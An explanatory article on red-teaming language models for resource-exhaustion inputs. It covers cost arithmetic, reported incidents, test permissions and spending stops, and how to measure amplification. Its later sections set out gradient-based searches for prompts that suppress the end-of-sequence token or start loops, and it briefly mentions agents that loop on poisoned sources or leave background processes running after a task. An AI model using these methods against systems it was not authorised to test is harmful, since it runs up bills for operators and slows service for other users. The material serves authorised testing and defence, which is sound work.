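# Testing a language model for its most expensive inputs, and limiting what they can cost

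## Why some prompts cost far more than others

A large language model reads text and writes text in reply. Running one costs money for every piece of text it reads and, above all, for every piece it writes. Most requests to a given application cost roughly the same, but a few cost tens of times more, usually because the reply is much longer than the task needs. Researchers have studied inputs with this effect since about 2020, under several names. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists energy-latency attacks, sponge attacks, slowdown attacks and resource-consumption denial of service. Security practitioners also use the term "denial of wallet". Anyone who runs a model has reason to find such inputs before others do, and to limit what any one of them can cost.

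### How a reply comes about

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model generates its reply one token at a time. At each step, it processes the prompt and the reply so far, then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and the reply ends when the software picks it.

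The end-of-sequence token is the only thing inside the model that ends a reply. If that token stays improbable, generation continues until something outside the model stops it, normally an output cap, a limit in the serving software on how many tokens one request may generate.

Hardware can process many of a prompt's tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is available from the start. The model has to generate a reply's tokens in sequence, since each depends on the one before. Servers keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory to avoid computing them again, but every new token still requires a pass through the model and another read of those stored results. According to Gu and colleagues, the way to make this kind of generation use more computation is to increase the number of steps, since no single step is especially demanding. The difference between reading a prompt and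 generating a reply is a large part of why providers usually charge several times more for an output token than for an input token.

Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, in which they work towards an answer before giving it. They produce these tokens the same way as any others. Providers often hide them from the user but usually still bill them as output. Gu and colleagues cite a report of one harmless-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

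### What a request costs, and who pays

For a provider that bills by the token, the cost of one request is

**cost = input price × input tokens + output price × (reasoning tokens + answer tokens)**

Real price lists also include discounts for input the server has recently processed, charges for tools, and other items, but input and output tokens make up most of the bill. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (the prices are invented).

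| Request | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 0 | 500 | $0.0054 |
| Very long answer | 200 | 0 | 20,000 | $0.2004 |
| Very long hidden reasoning | 200 | 19,500 | 500 | $0.2004 |
| Very long prompt | 97,700 | 0 | 500 | $0.2004 |

The second request costs about 37 times as much as the first, though its prompt isn't any longer. Even in the first, ordinary request, the reply accounts for about 93% of the cost. The expense of the third request is hard to see on screen, because the user sees a 500-token answer, as in the first, and the extra 19,500 tokens appear only in the usage record. To reach the same bill through input, someone would have to paste in nearly 98,000 tokens. A prompt that long is easy to notice and refuse before the model runs, but the length of a reply is not known until the model has written it.

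The ratio depends on what else is in the prompt. Many applications put thousands of tokens of standing instructions or retrieved documents in front of whatever the user types. Add 5,000 such tokens to both of the first two requests and the costs become $0.0154 and $0.2104, a ratio of under 14. The runaway reply still wastes the same 19.5 cents. A multiple therefore means little without the ordinary request behind it, and applications with heavy prompts will look safer by this measure than they are in dollars. (Agents, which are models that call tools over many turns, tend to resend their growing history at each turn, so there the input term can become large too.)

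Who pays for an expensive prompt depends on how the provider bills. Under per-token billing, the holder of the API key, the credential that identifies a paying account, pays. This is typically the company that built the application, so a stranger typing into a public support chatbot spends the company's money. Under a subscription, the customer pays a flat fee and the provider absorbs the cost of a long reply, up to a usage limit. Past that limit, the customer loses the service for a while, so an attacker can lock a team out by using up its allowance.

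An organisation that hosts a model on its own machines pays for the hardware, either upfront or by the hour, rather than per token. While an accelerator is writing 20,000 useless tokens in a runaway reply, it is not serving other people, who wait longer. If the delays are bad enough, the organisation buys more machines. Gu and colleagues stress that the harm does not depend only on how many times longer than usual a reply is. A reply forty times the usual length may do little harm to a system with spare capacity and a firm ceiling, but may do more to a busy system with a shared queue.

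### One costly request against a flood of cheap ones

Conventional denial-of-service attacks send so many requests, or such large ones, that the network or server cannot keep up. The usual defences count requests and measure their size. A prompt that takes a lot of computation gets past both checks because it can be a single well-formed request of ordinary length. According to Gu and colleagues, the most similar older attack is the algorithmic-complexity attack, in which a short string makes a badly designed text-matching rule run for an extremely long time.

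At the invented prices, a limit of 60 requests per user per hour holds ordinary spending to about 32 cents per user per hour. If every request draws a 20,000-token reply, the same limit allows about $12. This familiar defence still helps, because it bounds how often someone can send an expensive prompt, but it doesn't limit the cost of each request. An attacker can also combine expensive prompts with heavy traffic, and a prompt that reliably costs 37 times the norm does the same damage with one thirty-seventh of the requests.

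### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Replies run long in two ways. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by whether the extra text still serves the task and whether the model is still on course to stop.

Overthinking is output that stays on the task and would end normally, but is far longer than the task needs. In the standard example, a reasoning model asked to add 2 and 3 may reach the answer, check it, try another method, and check that before replying.

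Unbounded drift is output that has left the task or lost its normal stopping behaviour, typically by falling into a loop. For example, a model listing a country's rivers might reach the last one and then repeat that line several thousand times. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the probability of producing the same text rose rapidly once a repetition had begun, which leaves less and less probability for the end-of-sequence token. Another study they discuss describes repetition as what models fall back on when no continuation looks plausible.

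Length alone does not show whether a reasoning model is checking its work or repeating itself. A model that keeps returning to the same doubt may start by doing the first and end up doing the second. Zhang and colleagues classify such a case by what mainly causes the output to continue.

This difference affects what a tester can learn from a reply's length. An overthinking reply ends on its own, so its length reflects the model and the prompt. A drifting reply often continues until it reaches the output cap, so if a tester records 16,000 tokens, that may just be the cap.

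The cap at least sets a firm upper bound on the output cost of one request, equal to the output price times the cap. Without such a bound, "most expensive input" should be taken loosely. Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or exhaustively established. They observe that most studies do neither, and instead find expensive inputs by searching.

### Sponge examples and the translation models

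Early work concerned other kinds of model, but the idea carried over to language models. In "Sponge Examples" (2021), Shumailov and colleagues looked for inputs that made a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. One method relied on the fact that some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Many of the numbers inside a network are zero for a typical input, but a sponge example leaves few zeros to skip. This method matters less for a language model on an ordinary graphics processor because, as Gu and colleagues point out, the standard software for such processors generally does not skip scattered zeros.

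The attack on stopping did carry over. Machine translation systems of the time already generated their output token by token until they produced an end-of-sequence token. In 2022, a testing method called NMTSloth showed that very small changes to a source sentence could delay that token until the translation reached its maximum length. The NMTSloth paper reported that 1,370 of 1,455 publicly available translation models, about 94%, had a maximum of between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the length of a normal translation.

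Developers can end up setting the cap far too high because they cannot know in advance how long a translation will be, and cutting off a legitimate sentence is a visible bug. A cap that is ten times too high does no harm until somebody looks for an input that reaches it. The figures are a poor guide to current systems, since a runaway reply of 600 tokens would be unremarkable from a chatbot today and reasoning models are allowed far more.

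### How seriously to take it

Practitioners now rate the risk more highly than they did. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, published a new list for language-model applications, which it says draws on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). "Unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The term covers any application that allows excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, whether the result is an outage, a ruinous bill or a copy of the model trained on its outputs.

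That sixth-place ranking isn't evidence about costly prompts in particular, partly because it mostly reflects what experts worry about. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the OWASP document, a vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of the weight. The remaining quarter comes from a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

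The category is also broad. Invicti attributes the rise to a shift in emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where an attacker triggers expensive computation while spending almost nothing. The document's list of ways to do this includes both stolen credentials and crafted prompts, which are very different events, and only one of them is common.

There is almost no record of deliberate attacks with costly prompts. Emma Stevens, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, described the threat in July 2026 and called it "token torching". In *Token Torching*, she distinguishes prompts that ask outright for long or repetitive output from material hidden in documents, such as contradictions for the model to reconcile or puzzles for it to solve. She told IT Brew, for its article *Meet the newest AI security threat*, that she had found 275 results on the deep and dark web in which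 people claimed to have done this or discussed how to do it. None came with proof, and Bitsight had seen no confirmed case.

Forcepoint, another security company, simulated an attack on an agent in September 2026. SC Media describes a research assistant that encountered a poisoned source that kept returning more "related topics" to look up. With no limits of its own, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget and similar controls, it made one call, for 2 cents. The $10 is not much of a finding, because Forcepoint chose both the 500-call ceiling and the price of 2 cents per call for the demonstration. The test shows that the mechanism works in a simulation, but Forcepoint said it had not yet seen a real example.

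Both companies sell security products and have every reason to publicise a real case, so their admissions are fairly credible. They don't prove that there are no cases, though, because a costly prompt can look like an ordinary request and organisations are slow to notice even enormous overspending. METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, lost $600,000 worth of model credits to thieves who had taken one of its API keys, and nobody realised for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). A loss of a few thousand dollars from costly prompts could easily be mistaken for higher spending in a busy month.

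Stolen access is where the documented money has gone, and the reports kept coming through the autumn:

- On October 16, 2026, attackers breached OpenCode Console, a service that manages programmers' credentials for AI providers. Users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).
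- Days later intruders took customers' stored secrets from the hosting platform Railway, which led to about $740,000 in unauthorised AI use. Under30CEO's *API Key Security Lessons From Railway's $740K AI Bill* adds that Railway promised to cover whatever the AI providers would not refund.
- In November, Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) relayed findings from Google and its subsidiary Mandiant on thieves who resell access to other people's accounts. One of them made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly a million dollars.

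That last case comes to at least 17 calls a second, at an average of no more than about $2 each. Two dollars is about 370 times the cost of the ordinary request in the table above, but it isn't evidence of crafted prompts, because paying customers who run long jobs on the most expensive models would produce the same average.

The motives also differ. A stolen key is worth money, and one resale service in Google's findings charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. Making someone else's model write 20,000 tokens of nonsense earns nothing, so the plausible attackers are people who want to cause disruption, distract a security team or be a nuisance. Zhang and colleagues also note that most published methods, especially those that produce drift, assume access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), which an outsider does not have for a commercial model.

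High costs can also arise by accident. A badly written document can set an agent looping all night and leave its operator with the same bill as a document planted by a saboteur. Zhang and colleagues cite work on computer-use agents that may start background processes with no clear stopping condition, which keep consuming resources after the task is done. They also mention the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of how much computation its reasoning would need exhausted the available capacity. Their source for the DeepSeek account is a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, so it deserves some caution.

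## Planning the test: permission, access, baseline and measure

A test for expensive prompts runs up a bill or ties up a server, as an attacker would on a larger scale, so the testers need permission beforehand. They also have to make several other decisions before sending the first prompt, because these determine what the results will mean.

### Permission

The tester needs written permission from the system's owner that specifies which parts of the application will be tested, the dates, a spending limit, and a person who can stop the test at short notice. Inside a company, an email from whoever holds the budget may be enough.

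If the application calls a model hosted by another company, the application's owner cannot give permission for that company, so the tester also has to read the provider's terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from November 20, 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". They allow model evaluation and benchmarking within limits that mainly concern training rival models, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks and developing tools for them. On certain conditions, it exempts security testing on systems that the tester owns, operates or has the owner's authorisation to test.

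Microsoft is stricter and forbids denial-of-service testing of any kind on its Azure cloud, whatever authorisation the customer holds. It also forbids automated testing that generates excessive traffic. It refers people who want to test Azure OpenAI deployments to separate guidance on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

None of these rules makes clear whether a search for long replies counts as denial-of-service testing. One prompt that draws 16,000 tokens from the tester's own deployment is very different from a flood of traffic, but thousands of them in an afternoon are more like one. The sensible course is to send the provider a description of the test, including the number of requests, the output cap and the peak rate, and to wait for a written answer. That answer is worth keeping at hand because Microsoft warns that its automated abuse detection occasionally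 flags legitimate tests, and that it may interrupt even a valid one.

### Separate capacity and a spending stop

The test should run on a staging copy with the same model, settings, standing instructions, tools and caps as the live application, but no real users. On a shared server, even a few expensive requests slow the service for everyone. *Chatter Attack* (2026) sent mixed traffic to a small reasoning model at a fixed rate, for example 20 requests a minute. When one request in ten was hostile, the wait for the first token of a reply rose two- to threefold, and the server's output fell from about 80 tokens a second to under 60. Even when only one request in a hundred was hostile, response times fluctuated noticeably.

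With a hosted model, the test and the customer's live application share a rate allowance instead. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets limits for a whole organisation. The lowest standard limit it lists for Claude Fable 5 models is 100,000 output tokens a minute. Six 16,000-token replies a minute would nearly use that up, and the live application would get errors. Customers can divide an account into workspaces with lower limits, but Anthropic doesn't allow a spending limit on the default workspace, so the test needs a new workspace.

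The test script should count its own spending, but the provider's billing system or a gateway (a server that all the test's requests pass through) must also be able to stop the spending. A script with faulty retry logic, or one that leaves hidden reasoning tokens out of its count, will keep spending when it should stop.

Providers' spending controls vary, and some don't stop spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which sends a message and lets traffic continue, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail after a short delay. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that blocks new requests but lets those in progress finish at the customer's expense, and it advises setting the cap slightly below the real limit. For Gemini models, Google's *Billing* says that spending data can lag by about ten minutes and that batch jobs and agent sessions may overrun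 the cap. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens, a test that keeps 50 requests running at once, each producing 100 tokens a second, would spend about $30 during a ten-minute delay.

Prepaid credit also limits the loss, although Google says a balance can briefly go negative. When the balance reaches zero, every key under that billing account stops working, including the live application's. A test therefore needs its own billing account, with automatic top-up switched off.

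These limits also reset every month. A forgotten script that is still retrying at the end of October will start spending again on November 1, so the tester should delete the test's API key when the work is done. Once somebody lifts a Google Cloud cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they raise the amount. The cap also doesn't shut down rented machines, so a tester who hosts the model on cloud hardware needs to set a fixed shutdown time.

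### Paths, access and the imagined attacker

A path is one route a request can take through an application, defined by its endpoint (the address that receives the request), model, settings, tools and content sources. Behind the same login, a support site might have a chat box with a 1,000-token cap and a document summariser that uses a reasoning model with a 16,000-token cap. A tester would learn little about the summariser by testing the chat box. The tester should list every path, including rare ones such as a fallback to a larger model, and agree with the owner which are in scope.

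A system that chains several models together needs to be tested as a whole, not just one model at a time. Gu and colleagues cite AESOP, an attack on such a system, which increased computation 117-fold when aimed at the most vulnerable single model and 2,407-fold when aimed at the most expensive route through the system.

The next decision is how much the tester may see. White-box testing uses the model's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the model's probabilities. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs, including the token counts in the usage record and the response time. Response time alone can guide a search. A company that rents a commercial model has to test black-box. One that serves a model with published weights should normally test white-box, since an attacker can download the same weights. White-box tests of a privately trained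 model also help find weaknesses quickly, but they overstate what an outsider could achieve until somebody reproduces the result through the public interface.

That judgement depends on the imagined attacker. The plan should state what the attacker can control, such as a typed prompt, a document the application will retrieve or the output of a tool. It should also state what they know about the model and how many attempts they get.

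The plan should also cover who pays for the attempts. A stranger using a free chatbot pays nothing, but a customer of a metered API pays for the long reply, and the provider may even profit from it, so the provider's concern is the delay to other customers. If there is no attacker, only ordinary users who occasionally trigger a very long reply, the test should draw on ordinary traffic.

### What to maximise

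| Quantity | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, including reasoning tokens | To compare prompts on one model and path | Leaves out input, tools and price differences |
| Money | When somebody pays by the token, or a request uses several models or paid tools | Changes with prices and discounts |
| Response time | When a person or program is waiting and will give up at some point | Varies with hardware and load |
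| Energy | When the model runs on a battery, or on machines short of power or cooling | API customers cannot measure it |
| Slowdown for other users | When many people share the same servers | Requires a realistic stream of traffic |

Output tokens are the best default measure. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting at least one measure of work, such as the number of generation steps, alongside any timing, because nobody can interpret a timing without knowing the exact hardware, batch size and serving software. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) measures reply length in words, which may be adequate for image descriptions, but a long run of symbols without spaces could be thousands of tokens and count as only one word.

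Response time is the right objective only if a longer wait causes something to fail. Gu and colleagues give a simple model for this. Let T be the ordinary time for a request, f the share of that time spent in the stage under attack, and A the factor by which the attack slows that stage. If the stages run one after another and nothing else changes, the whole request takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. It misses a deadline D only if

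**A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f**

Suppose an ordinary request takes 4 seconds, half of it spent generating the reply, and the user's software times out after 10 seconds. Generation then has to take more than four times as long as usual before the request fails. If generation accounts for only a tenth of the ordinary time, it has to take more than sixteen times as long. A tester who knows these figures can tell whether tripling the length of a reply would make the request fail or only slow it down.

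A test that maximises reply length can miss the prompts that do the most harm to other users. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attack on the serving software, which decides whose request runs next and how to divide up memory. Gu and colleagues report that, in their experiments, direct pressure on the scheduler and memory mattered more than long output alone. They measured the damage by ordinary users' response times, under traffic modelled on about 10 million real requests. The attack cost 40% less at busy times, when ordinary requests had already filled much of the memory. It failed when the researchers spread the model over eight processors. Such results depend on the prompt, the machine and the level of traffic, so the report has to specify all three. Gu and colleagues also ask for ordinary users' median, 95th-percentile and 99th-percentile waits, and for the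 rate at which the server completes useful requests.

Agents add further units. *OverServe* (2026), an attack on agents that work through business software, counts tool calls on most of its benchmarks, API requests on one and elapsed seconds on another. Its factor of about 94 for API requests can't be compared with a factor of 10 for tool calls, because a tool call may cost a fraction of a cent or several dollars. Money is usually the only common unit for a test that covers several such paths.

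### The amplification factor

Once the tester has chosen a quantity, the amplification factor expresses how far an input exceeds the norm. Gu and colleagues define it as

**AF(x) = M(x) / median of M over B(x)**

Here x is the test input, M is the chosen quantity, and B(x) is a set of ordinary inputs matched to x. The benign baseline is what these ordinary requests use on the same path. They should match the test input in model, generation settings, hardware, batch size, number of concurrent requests and kind of task. The tester has to choose the set before seeing the results. One odd request has little effect on a median over many requests, whereas a single hand-picked reference could produce almost any ratio.

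Testers must never match requests by the quantity the attack is meant to increase. Suppose a request for a summary draws a reply of 8,000 tokens. A tester might compare it with ordinary requests that also drew about 8,000 tokens, mostly translations and long reports. The factor would then be about 1, and the finding would disappear. If the tester instead compares it with ordinary summaries, which have a median of 300 tokens, the factor is about 27. In the words of Gu and colleagues, the first method lets "the attack influence its own denominator". If the tester made the input by altering an ordinary prompt, the right denominator is the length of the reply to the original prompt.

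Ratios also cause trouble when the baseline is small or zero. If ordinary requests on a path make no tool calls, the ratio is undefined, and the tester should report the absolute number instead of inventing a small baseline to divide by. When there is a ratio, the tester should report the absolute increase with it, because ten times a 50-token reply adds 450 tokens, while twice a 5,000-token reply adds 5,000.

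Published factors often use a different definition. In network security, the term means the size of a response divided by the size of the request. *ReasoningBomb* (2026), an attack on reasoning models, gives the example of a 64-byte query that can draw a 3,000-byte answer. The paper defines its own ratio against a benign baseline, but Gu and colleagues point out that its reported figure of 286.7 compares the output with the length of the attacker's prompt. Compared with ordinary queries, the same attack drew only six to seven times as many tokens. Dividing output length by prompt length would give a score of 50 to a ten-token question with a normal 500-token answer.

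The numerator can also mislead. For command-line tasks, *OverServe* divides the time of a selected attacked run by the median ordinary time, and reports factors from 12 to 53. These factors are fair evidence of what the attack can do, but they don't show its usual effect. Repeating one attack input doesn't show that either, because the repeats measure how much results vary for that input, not how other attack inputs behave.

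Gu and colleagues also want the attacker's cost reported beside the victim's, because they find that most papers give only the victim's. The attacker's cost includes finding the input once and delivering it each time, including failed attempts. The victim's cost includes only the extra expense, since the victim would have paid for an ordinary reply anyway. If somebody spends $40 finding a prompt that makes a free chatbot write 19,500 unnecessary tokens, and each such reply costs the chatbot's owner an extra 19.5 cents, the owner's loss exceeds the attacker's after 206 messages. If only one message in four triggers the long reply, that takes about 820 messages, which an hourly limit could spread over days. This comparison is most useful for attackers who care about money. Somebody who wants to disrupt a service may be willing to spend more than the victim loses.

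### How a cap determines the result

Suppose a path's ordinary replies have a median of 300 tokens, and one input produces a reply that always runs to the output cap. With the same prompt and model, that input's amplification factor is about 13 under a 4,000-token cap and about 53 under a 16,000-token cap. Gu and colleagues conclude that for attacks of this kind, the factor mostly reflects the ratio of the cap, which the operator chose, to the ordinary reply length.

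For the same reason, published results are a poor way to rank attacks. Zhang and colleagues' table of earlier methods lists 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 8,192 for different attacks, and "4x" for another. The first four are typical settings for a cap, so a ranking by these numbers may largely reflect the experimenters' settings.

A tester should therefore report the cap, the benign median and the share of runs that reached the cap. Two prompts whose replies reach the cap look equally bad, even if one reply would have ended at 5,000 tokens and the other would never have ended. The tester can tell them apart by rerunning both prompts on the staging copy with a higher cap. The headline figure should still come from the live setting, because that setting determines what the owner would pay. A reply that reaches the cap is also cut off, so the tester should count it as a failed answer as well as an expensive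 one.

### The highest observed cost and the true maximum

A search tries a limited number of inputs and keeps the one that produces the most output tokens. If the longest output from 10,000 attempts is 9,000 tokens, the true maximum is at least 9,000, but the search gives no upper limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so a search can try only a tiny fraction of them. A better search method or another week's work might find an input that produces more. The firm upper limit is normally the cap on output tokens. If the cap is 16,000 in this example, the maximum is between 9,000 and 16,000 tokens, and a budget should assume 16,000.

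A tester can use ordinary traffic to estimate an upper limit on how often very long replies occur. Suppose the tester draws n ordinary prompts independently and at random from the application's logs, and none of the replies exceeds 4,000 tokens. If p is the true share of ordinary prompts whose replies exceed this length, the chance of seeing none among n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

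With 1,000 prompts the bound is 0.3%, so an application with 100,000 requests a day could still produce 300 overlong replies daily. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent and representative of future use. A thousand messages from 40 long conversations are less informative than a thousand independent ones, and logs from before a new feature provide no information about how people will use it.

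The bound does not apply to deliberate search, because 0.3% is a share of ordinary traffic and an attacker does not pick prompts at random from that traffic. The attacker needs only one prompt that works, which may be a string an ordinary user would almost never type, and can send it as often as the rate limit allows. A tester also cannot get a bound of 0.3% from 1,000 failed search attempts. The attempts are not independent, since each usually builds on the one before, and they are not a random sample of the prompts an attacker might try.

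## Searching with access to the model's weights

A tester who has the model's weights can use software to estimate how each possible replacement for each token in a prompt would affect the model's tendency to stop. The tester can then search for prompts that produce long replies by making many small edits guided by these estimates, rather than by guessing.

### Why the search needs a substitute for length

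The number of tokens in the reply is hard to maximise directly. It has no usable gradient, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and the tester can only swap one whole token for another. The length also varies for the same prompt, because the software picks the reply's tokens partly at random. Measuring the length for one candidate prompt requires generating the entire reply.

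The tester therefore chooses a loss, a number computed from the model's internal values that should fall as replies get longer. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and its probabilities vary smoothly with those numbers, so a loss built from the probabilities has a gradient. The software can often compute this loss in one pass through the model.

The probability of the end-of-sequence token is the natural place to start. Suppose it is q at every step, and the output cap allows R tokens. The average length of a reply is then

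**(1 − (1 − q)ᴿ) / q**

Under a 16,000-token cap, replies average 500 tokens when q is 1 in 500 and about 8,000 when q is 1 in 10,000. In a real reply q changes from step to step, but the formula shows how much extra output a drop in an already small probability can cause.

A search can also lower the loss without lengthening replies, so every few hundred steps the tester should generate several replies from the best prompt so far and check their lengths.

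### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The usual search method is greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for a different purpose, to find text that makes a model begin its answer to a forbidden request with an agreeable phrase. With a different loss, the same procedure searches for long replies:

1. The tester puts a short string of arbitrary tokens before or after an ordinary request.
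2. The software computes the loss and its gradient at each position in the string. The gradient gives one number for every token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how the loss would change if that token stood there instead.
3. At each position, the software shortlists the tokens with the largest predicted fall in the loss.
4. It draws a batch of random replacements from the shortlists and computes the true loss for each.
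5. It keeps the replacement with the lowest loss and starts again from step 2.

A 20-token string and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 2 million single-token replacements, and one gradient calculation estimates the effect of each. The estimates are rough because they assume a tiny change, while replacing a token is a large one, so the software has to test a batch of replacements before choosing one. *Chatter Attack* ran 3,000 steps with 64 samples per step, or about 192,000 tests, to find one 20-token string.

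The method is greedy because it evaluates only one replacement at a time. It can get stuck on a string that no single replacement improves, even if changing two tokens together would help. The simplest remedy is to run it again from a different starting string.

### Making the model less likely to stop

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, worked directly on the end-of-sequence token. Their method, Engorgio, minimises

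**L = Σᵢ pᵢ(end) + λ Σᵢ H(wᵢ₊₁, pᵢ)**

Here pᵢ is the model's probability distribution for the token after position i, and pᵢ(end) is the probability of the end-of-sequence token. The first sum adds this probability over every position in the prompt and the reply, because nobody can know in advance where the model would otherwise have stopped.

Computing the probabilities in the first sum requires a reply, which the model hasn't written yet, so Engorgio optimises an imagined reply along with the prompt. Minimising the second sum keeps that reply close to what the model would actually write. Otherwise, the search could make stopping improbable in a text that the model would never produce. Here wᵢ₊₁ is the imagined token at the next position, and H is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives that token a low probability. Dong and colleagues set the weight λ to 1.

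Engorgio uses ordinary gradient descent instead of GCG. For each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a weight, feeds the model the weighted blend of token embeddings, and adjusts those weights. The weights tend to settle on one token per position, and the first 32 of those tokens become the prompt. The search takes about 200 steps. For LLaMA-7B, a small open model from 2023, it took 165 seconds on one H100, a data-centre processor, which would cost about 14 cents at a hypothetical rental price of $3 an hour.

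Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models and summarise the effect as replies roughly 2 to 13 times longer, reaching over 90% of the length limit. Individual models varied more than that. Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, reached the limit in only 60% of runs. LLaMA-2-7B reached it every time, but its ordinary replies already averaged 819 tokens under a limit of 1,024, so they grew by a factor of only 1.25. Samantha had the largest increase, from 314 tokens to 3,952 under a limit of 4,096. Under a limit of 1,024, its replies grew by a factor of only about 4, because the limit again restricted the increase.

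The same experiments also tested simpler methods. Prompts that simply asked for a longer answer shortened Samantha's replies to 82 tokens, compared with 232 for ordinary prompts. LLMEffiChecker, which makes small changes to ordinary text as NMTSloth did, had little effect on most of the fine-tuned models. Dong and colleagues suggest that recent models handle typing errors better.

Engorgio's main weakness is randomness, because one unexpected token can make the reply diverge from the text assumed in the search. Temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token, and the main results for the fine-tuned models come from a very low temperature of 0.1. At 0.7, which is closer to what a chatbot might use, the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 98% to 33% for one model and from 90% to 24% for another.

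At the higher temperatures, replies tended to be either very short or close to the length limit. Some models replied briefly that they did not understand. If the chance of stopping were constant throughout a reply, many replies would have been of intermediate length, so the outcome probably depends on how the reply begins. Putting a plain-language instruction before the optimised string helped a lot at a temperature of 0.7, and raised one model's share from 33% to 83%.

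### Driving the model into repetition

Another approach tries to start a loop instead of targeting the end-of-sequence token. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, LoopLLM does this with an entropy-based search. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is almost certain.

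When a model is in a loop, its next token is almost certainly the one that came at the same point in the previous round. This low-entropy state leaves almost no probability for the end-of-sequence token. The search is easier than Engorgio's because it only needs to start the loop, and the repetition then reinforces itself. However, many serving systems offer a repetition penalty, which can disrupt the loop by lowering the probability of tokens the model has already used. A tester should therefore run this kind of search with the live application's penalty switched on.

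An earlier attack by Geiping and colleagues tried to force the repetition word for word, using GCG to find a prompt whose reply would begin with "Hello There" repeated 24 times. *Chatter Attack* argues that such long targets are a mistake. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, and the model has to produce every token of the target in order. One wrong token can completely change the rest of the reply. If each token has a 90% chance of being right, the model completes an 8-token target 43% of the time, but a 48-token target only 0.6% of the time.

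The test results fit this argument. On R1-7b, a small reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1, the repetition target raised the average length of replies to grade-school maths problems from 424 tokens to 1,159. The margin of error was more than half of that figure. On QwQ-32b, another reasoning model, replies with the repetition target were shorter than ordinary ones.

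*Chatter Attack* extends the criticism to Engorgio, which produced only 569 tokens on R1-7b in the same tests. The criticism is weaker here because Engorgio does not prescribe a particular reply. Dong and colleagues had already rejected long fixed targets on similar grounds. The comparison also put Engorgio at a disadvantage. The temperature was 0.6, and the search assumed a maximum length of 2,048 tokens although the cap was 16,384. The model also had a maths problem to answer, whereas Dong and colleagues had sent their prompts alone.

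### A short, doubtful opening

The Chatter method sets a target for only the first few words of the reply. The target is a short phrase that suggests the problem is less simple than it looks, and the idea is that a reasoning model which starts in doubt will keep reconsidering. The loss has three parts:

**L = α L₁ + β L₂ + λ L₃**

**L₁ = −Σₘ log p(yₘ | a, x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)**

**L₂ = −Σₗ Σᵢ Σⱼ Aₗ(i, j)**

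**L₃ = Σₖ Σᵥ pₖ(v) log pₖ(v)**

L₁ falls as the target phrase becomes more probable. In its formula, a is the string being optimised, x is the user's question, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target phrase.

L₂ is meant to keep the opening phrase influential thousands of tokens later. It uses attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. Aₗ(i, j) is the attention in layer l from position i to position j. The sum covers positions j in the opening phrase and positions i at and just after words such as "wait" and "however", where a reasoning model often changes its line of reasoning. In the experiments, attention from these later positions to the opening phrase was lower in failed attacks.

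L₃ is the negative of the entropy, so minimising it spreads the model's probability over more tokens, whereas a loop concentrates it on a few. A model usually becomes more certain as it approaches an answer, and minimising L₃ counteracts this.

The choice of phrase is a compromise, because one that strongly encourages long reasoning may be so unusual that the search can't make the model produce it. *Chatter Attack* compares eight candidates by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model, and chooses the one with the lowest, a phrase about needing to add a twist. The paper claims more generally that phrases expressing doubt suit the model best, but a candidate about thinking again and again had one of the highest perplexities of the eight. A tester would do better to try several phrases than to rely on a rule about doubt.

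L₁, the part of the loss that covers the opening, produces most of the extra length by itself. With all three parts of the loss, R1-7b's replies to the grade-school problems averaged 13,346 tokens, 31.5 times the ordinary length. With L₁ alone they averaged 8,088, or 19 times the ordinary length. Removing either of the other two parts gave averages between 9,200 and 9,600.

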